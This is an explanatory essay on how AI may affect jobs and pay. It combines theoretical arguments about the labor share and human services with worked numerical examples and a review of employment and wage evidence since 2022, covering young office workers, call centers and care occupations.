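### A falling share and rising pay

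People can earn more even if Trammell is right about the labor share. A simple example is an economy with 60 workers, where people spend all their income on goods and human services. Workers receive half of the spending on goods and all of the spending on human services. AI then takes over all the work of making goods, so the 40 workers who made them move into human services. Later, AI invents new kinds of goods. The dollar amounts hold the price of the original goods constant.

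| | Before AI | Machines make all the goods | Machines also invent new goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $6 million | $18 million | $60 million |
| Share of spending on human services | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Wages from making goods | $2.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Wages from human services | $1.2 million | $7.2 million | $9 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Pay per worker | $60,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

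The relational sector's share of spending doubles, as Imas predicts, then falls when new goods appear, as Trammell predicts. The labor share falls both times, while pay rises. In the middle column, the labor share falls even though people spend more on human services, because workers no longer earn wages from making goods.

Part of the raise goes to higher prices, since an hour of someone's care now costs more. If pay doubled, a worker who used to buy $48,000 of goods and $12,000 of services would have to pay $24,000 for the same services. The old standard of living would then cost $72,000, leaving $48,000 of the new $120,000 in pay.

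Pay in the last column depends on how much the new goods add to income. If income reached only $36 million, the 15 percent spent on human services would come to $90,000 per worker, a quarter less than before the new goods appeared. In the example, all 60 workers are also equally good at human services and can switch jobs at once. Imas told Fortune that "the speed of change really matters" to whether the hopeful version comes true.

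The limit on customers' time that Trammell describes is a bigger threat to pay. Most human services take up some of that time. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth $50 to someone, and an evening of machine-made entertainment at home is worth $40 and costs nothing. She will pay up to $10 for a ticket. If better machines make the evening at home worth $80, she won't go to the concert even for free. If most customers were like her, musicians' pay would collapse even though people liked concerts as much as before. Time matters less for a patient in a hospital bed, who has few better ways to spend it than talking to a nurse.

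### Machines that hire nobody

Patel adds a different reason to expect a shrinking share. Robots that build factories or do research don't share people's preference for a human barista. People spend part of their income on each other's work and part on machine-made goods, and the owners of the machines can use them to build more machines. The money spent on machine-made goods then leaves the human economy, and little of it has to come back.

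In the example's last column, suppose the owners of machines reinvest half of the $60 million and machines do all the building. If people spend 15 percent of the remaining $30 million on human services, each worker earns $75,000 instead of $150,000. But the extra machines also make the economy grow, and pay would return to $150,000 once national income reached $120 million. Reinvestment that buys no human services can therefore still leave workers better off later, provided the owners keep spending a steady share of their income on those services.

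That spending might not stay steady. Patel observes that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it compounds. Big savers like him would eventually own most of the wealth, as in Trammell and Patel's argument about inequality. Imas answers that if people have all the goods they want, each additional machine will earn less, so the rich will spend more and invest less. He also notes that two centuries of investment have kept people employed. Patel replies that past investment needed workers to carry it out, and AI may remove that need.

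### Skills that come from living through things

Imas argues from what buyers want, whereas Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues from what machines can learn. He separates recorded knowledge, such as tax law, from "first-personal" skill, which someone acquires only by being a particular person in a particular situation. A doctor gains some of this skill by sitting with many patients as they hear bad news. Because AI learns from records, Wong sets its first-personal skill at exactly zero, however much compute it has.

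Some tasks then stay with people permanently, depending on whether knowledge from records and first-personal skill are complements or substitutes within the task. Suppose a task needs both in equal measure, and a person has one unit of each. If the skills are fairly easy to substitute, with an elasticity of 2, a machine without first-personal skill matches the person once it has four times as much knowledge from records. A help desk may work like this, since customers forgive a lack of warmth if the answer is right. If the skills are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, the machine produces nothing, however much knowledge it has. Wong puts delivering a cancer diagnosis in this group.

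As compute gets cheaper, machines take over all the tasks they can do, and spending shifts to the rest. In Wong's main case, where half of all tasks are protected from automation, real pay for first-personal skill rises to about 4.5 times its starting level. Pay for ordinary cognitive skill dips by 6 percent, then reaches about 3.3 times its starting level, because people still need knowledge for the protected tasks. Pay for first-personal skill rises about 15-fold if a quarter of tasks are protected, but only 2.6-fold if 65 percent are. If the protected tasks mostly need knowledge from records, ordinary cognitive skill ends up paying more than first-personal skill.

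The argument is weakest in assuming that machines have zero first-personal skill. If a machine had half a person's first-personal skill and practically unlimited knowledge, it would match the person under the same formula, even when the skills are complements. Language models already comfort people in short text chats about as well as untrained strangers do, so they have learned something useful from records of how people comfort one another. Wong would reply that the records preserve the words but not the experience behind them. That is true, but a machine can take over a job without the experience if the words are enough for the customer.

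Wong's figures on occupations are more useful than his forecast. He scored 746 occupations on how much they involve caring for, persuading and working with other people. Nurses, elementary school teachers and managers scored high, while office clerks, bookkeepers and paralegals scored low. Yet both groups score about the same on common measures of exposure to AI. Those measures mostly track how much thinking a job takes, so they can't show which jobs customers or patients would want people to keep doing.

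### What buyers would pay for a person

Nobody has collected the data that could settle much of this dispute. Imas told Patel that economists can't say which jobs are relational, because they haven't measured what buyers would pay to keep a person involved. He proposes showing people versions of the same service at different prices, some entirely automated and some with a person doing one part, and using their choices to estimate how much they would pay for the person's involvement.

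A doctor might explain a diagnosis that software has made. If patients would pay $15 extra to talk with her for ten minutes instead of with a chatbot, the conversation is worth $90 an hour. If they would pay only $3 extra, it is worth $18 an hour, less the cost of her office. Patients prefer a person in both cases, but the preference is strong enough to support a well-paid job only in the first.

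Such a survey couldn't ask people about machine-made products that don't exist yet, as Patel points out, and Trammell's argument depends on those products. Preferences also change with use, as they did in the month-long study of ChatGPT users, so a survey in 2026 would measure how much people want a human doctor before most of them have had a good alternative.

### Poorer countries

Imas says that his argument applies best to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift to human services. Many poorer countries depend on making ordinary goods for rich ones, and he finds their prospects more worrying.

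Comin and colleagues estimate that a Tanzanian whose budget grows by 10 percent spends about 13 percent more on services, but automation abroad can shrink that budget instead. Suppose a town has 1,000 garment workers who each earn $150 a month and spend a fifth of it at local barbers, cafés and tutors. If robots in Germany make the shirts more cheaply and the workers lose their jobs, the town loses $150,000 a month in wages, and those local businesses lose $30,000 a month in sales. Shirts get cheaper in the town too, but that doesn't help people who have lost their income.

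Human services are also hard to export, because most require the provider and customer to be in the same room. A tutor in Nairobi can teach a child in London by video, but there she competes with AI tutors in the setting where her presence matters least. Tourism brings customers to the workers. Nurses and carers can move abroad and send money home, but rich countries' immigration rules limit how many can go.

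## Jobs and pay since generative AI arrived

Economists can partly test whether displaced workers move into human services, using nearly four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If the abundance scenario is starting to come true, routine jobs should be shrinking, strategic and caring jobs growing, pay in those jobs holding up, and overall employment high.

So far, total employment has held up, and care jobs have grown. Routine office work has shrunk, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people. But there is little sign that the people who lose out are moving into strategy or care.

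### Who is losing jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Dominski and colleagues use the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours.

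| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees, to June 2026 | Occupations that AI could affect more and less, by age | Ages 22 to 25: 19% fewer jobs than if employment had kept pace. Experienced workers: no comparable gap |
| Dominski and colleagues | A national sample of US workers, 2023 to 2026 | Occupations where AI's abilities grew more and less | All ages: no loss of jobs. Under 30: about 8% fewer workers for each standard deviation of growth in AI's abilities |
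| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, to December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT | No effect on earnings or hours. The data rule out average effects above 2% |

None of the three found widespread job losses. In the ADP records, employment rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where language models could speed up the most tasks.

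From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of people aged 22 to 25 working in the more exposed occupations fell 11 percent, while the number in the less exposed occupations rose 10 percent. The more exposed occupations therefore employed 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have if they had grown at the same rate as the less exposed ones. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

This gap came from companies hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not from firing them. Young workers left those jobs less often than before. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this with records of how people use Claude and found that each additional standard deviation of such use was associated with about 10 percent fewer workers aged 22 to 25. In jobs where people mostly use AI as a helper, employment was flat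 or rising, and workers in their forties gained slightly.

Dominski and colleagues found that most of the losses among people under 30 came from office and customer service jobs and fell mainly on people without a college degree. Programming and other technical jobs, where AI's abilities grew most, contributed little to the decline. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the same exposed occupations. The decline grew from 3 to 5 percent for each standard deviation over three-year periods ending in 2025 to about 8 percent over those ending in 2026.

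The scenario's first prediction looks roughly right, since routine office jobs for young people are declining. However, the people who benefit are older, better educated and already established in the job market.

### The missing office jobs

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

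The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". An office can shrink this way without dismissing anyone, so layoff figures would show nothing unusual. If ten people out of 100 leave in a year and the manager replaces only eight, the office has 98 people at the end of the year, and two people who would have been hired are looking elsewhere.

The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. The chart in Irwin and Brown's article shows actual white-collar employment at about 31.9 million and the trend at 33.4 million. If annual growth after 2019 would have been about 0.7 percentage points lower even without AI, there would be no gap. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

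The fall in actual employment is harder to dismiss. Finance, information and professional services normally add jobs steadily outside recessions. But according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), they cut jobs on net over three years of solid economic growth.

In the year to June 2026, according to the report, the share of job advertisements open to beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. The share barely changed across the broader economy. This fits the payroll data and is an early sign of the problem with training junior staff that former White House economists raised.

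### Other explanations

Critics disputed the Stanford economists' findings as soon as the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One objection is that higher interest rates discourage hiring, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT arrived. But higher rates discourage hiring most in industries such as construction, which AI barely affects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. That figure did not change when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

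The pandemic hiring boom explains more. Young people in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, and the other 17 or so took them below where they had started.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap halved to 9. Perhaps something other than AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

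Remote work may matter too, because it makes beginners harder to train. Dominski and colleagues found that accounting for how common remote work is in each occupation shrank the decline among people under 30 by up to half.

The ADP records also don't represent the whole country, since they include few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in these records but about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, small enough to be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, trace most of the difference between the two sources to education, health care and public administration, where many of the scenario's caring jobs are. Dominski and colleagues found a decline in a national survey, which makes it less likely that ADP's unusual clients explain all of the decline in its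 records.

The Danish study is the best evidence against AI as the cause of falling employment among young workers. Their employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in those that did not. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the workplaces that encouraged their use should have hired fewer beginners.

But that comparison can miss some losses. If a Danish insurer replaced its call center contract with a chatbot, the call center might cut staff without adopting AI itself. The comparison would count those losses among non-adopters, making AI's effect look smaller. An employer might also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year. The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents spread.

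AI probably explains some of the decline in young people's office jobs, since no other explanation accounts for all of it and the losses are largest where AI does the task itself. How much of the decline it explains is still unclear. Dominski and colleagues cite studies of official records in other Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers, and an American study that found no rise in unemployment among recent graduates through the summer of 2026.

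### Call centers

Call centers are a good test of the scenario because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The latest eight quarters are the only ones of the 70 since 2009 in which employment was lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow at about the same pace as other office work. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

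Companies could instead be moving the jobs to cheaper countries. The decline started in rich countries, and the Philippines, a center of outsourcing, is still adding jobs. Its outsourcing industry, which also includes software and back-office work, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, cited Philippine industry data showing that employment had nearly doubled since 2016. He argued that if AI were displacing workers on a large scale, it would displace those in the Philippines and India first, Fortune reports.

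Offshoring explains why the Philippines gains jobs while rich countries lose them, but not why the worldwide total is falling, because moving a job abroad doesn't eliminate it. A cheaper location should, if anything, encourage companies to employ more people. AI could be reducing the total while offshoring concentrates the remaining jobs in fewer countries.

Revelio Labs tracked where call center workers in middle-income countries went when they changed occupation. Only 10.8 percent reached technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI is likely to affect these jobs next, so many of these workers may have to move again.

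### Pay in exposed jobs

Employers have adjusted to AI through hiring rather than pay. In the ADP records, base pay followed nearly the same path in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and old workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily and said they were much more productive. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in the more exposed American occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment.

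Steady pay is weak evidence that AI leaves workers unharmed. Employers rarely cut current employees' pay, so wages may take years to respond. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. Average pay could also stay about the same if AI raises pay in some exposed jobs and lowers it in others, as in Autor and Thompson's theory.

### Care, teaching, hospitality and management

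Care work has grown as the scenario predicts. American health care added about 57,000 jobs a month in 2024, by the first official estimates. Dominski and colleagues found that the number of young workers held up in health care and service occupations but fell in offices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice, such as how to resolve conflicts or coach others.

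The growth in health care jobs probably has little to do with AI, since the American population is aging and health care was adding jobs long before ChatGPT. In the abundance scenario, people spend more on care because AI has made them richer, and that hasn't happened yet on a detectable scale.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes typical pay for each occupation every May, so its 2022 survey was the last before ChatGPT.

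| Occupation | Median pay, May 2022 | Median pay, May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | $30,200 | $34,900 | +16% |
| Waiters and waitresses | $29,100 | $33,800 | +16% |
| Mental health and addiction counselors | $49,700 | $59,200 | +19% |
| Registered nurses | $81,200 | $93,600 | +15% |
| Kindergarten and elementary teachers | $61,600 | $62,300 | +1% |
| Managers of all kinds | $107,400 | $122,100 | +14% |
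| Customer service representatives | $37,800 | $42,800 | +13% |
| All occupations | $46,300 | $49,500 | +7% |

Prices rose by about 7 percent over the same two years, so pay rose after inflation in every occupation in the table except teaching. Pay in care and management held up, as expected under the scenario. But customer service pay rose nearly as fast, which suggests that the cause was the shortage of workers after the pandemic rather than greater demand for human contact. The Bureau warns that its survey isn't designed for comparing years.

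For someone who has to switch jobs, pay levels matter more than pay changes. A customer service representative who became a home care aide in 2024 would typically have taken an 18 percent pay cut. One who became a nurse could have more than doubled her pay, but would first have needed a nursing degree and a license.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, project that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. They expect much of the job growth to be in health care, construction and management. They estimate that only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential.

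The skills that employers want don't clearly match the scenario either. According to Ramírez and colleagues, demand for familiarity with AI has grown elevenfold since 2022 and demand for adaptability fivefold, while demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled. These skills would help a worker cope with change, such as having to switch occupations, but they are not the same as comforting a patient or choosing a company's strategy.

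In Denmark, workers who changed occupations after adopting chatbots moved into better-paid ones on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. But the most common moves were into office support and IT support, where employers don't insist on formal qualifications. AI helped these people enter the kind of work that the scenario expects machines to take over. The workers who switched may also have been unusually ambitious, in which case they would have done well without a chatbot.

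### Why small effects so far settle little

Most workers still use AI lightly. In the Danish survey, 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had tried one at work, and about 7 percent used one every day. Where employers encouraged use, bought a business version and offered training, 93 percent had tried one, but only 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their employers got more work done without employing fewer people.

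Jobs can also survive the automation of their main task. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in higher demand, partly because the population is aging. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports.

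These data fit both a mild future, in which AI changes jobs slowly and rarely ends them, and a severe one. Suppose AI has eliminated 1 percent of jobs so far. If the losses double every year, they will reach 2 percent next year and 32 percent in five years. If they grow by one percentage point a year, they will also reach 2 percent next year, but only 6 percent in five years. Even next year's one-point rise could be hard to detect, because interest rates alone could easily change employment enough to hide it.

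Several of the models behind the more pessimistic forecasts also predict little disruption at first. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, wages rise slightly before they collapse, much as the number of horses grew for decades before collapsing.

Most of the evidence also concerns weaker AI than companies can buy now. Dominski and colleagues date the widespread use of agents at work to January 2026, so the Danish records cover none of that period, and even data that run to June 2026 cover only six months of it.

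In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter saying that AI could bring both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards within ten years, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

### The messy middle

Automation may displace many workers before it creates much new wealth, a period some writers on AI call the "messy middle."

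Suppose a country has 100 workers who together produce $10 million a year and earn $60,000 each. AI then takes over ten of the jobs at almost the same cost as the workers. Output stays at about $10 million because the same work gets done, and it rises only when the ten find other work. Until then, replacing their lost pay would take $600,000 a year, or 6 percent of output. If AI later raises output to $30 million, the same payment would take 2 percent, so support is hardest to afford before output grows, which is also when the need for it is greatest.

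American telephone operators went through a small version of this. In the early twentieth century, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of its network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, uses the different installation dates to compare cities.

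When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, most of the operators' jobs there disappeared. Young women who entered the labor market afterward were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, because clerical and restaurant work had grown. Former operators did worse, though total employment figures would not have shown it. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than operators in cities that had not yet switched, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

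The pattern since 2022 is nearly the reverse. Experienced office workers have mostly kept their jobs, while young people have had trouble finding them. That may be less painful at first, since a 23-year-old can change plans more easily than a 45-year-old. But the young women of the 1930s could move into office work, which was growing then and is now shrinking. AI is also spreading everywhere at once, whereas AT&T took decades to automate city by city.

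Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He thinks full employment should come before cash payments, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. Such a program could create the demand for care that, in the scenario, comes from richer consumers. But it would have to start during the messy middle, when AI has produced little extra revenue to pay for it.
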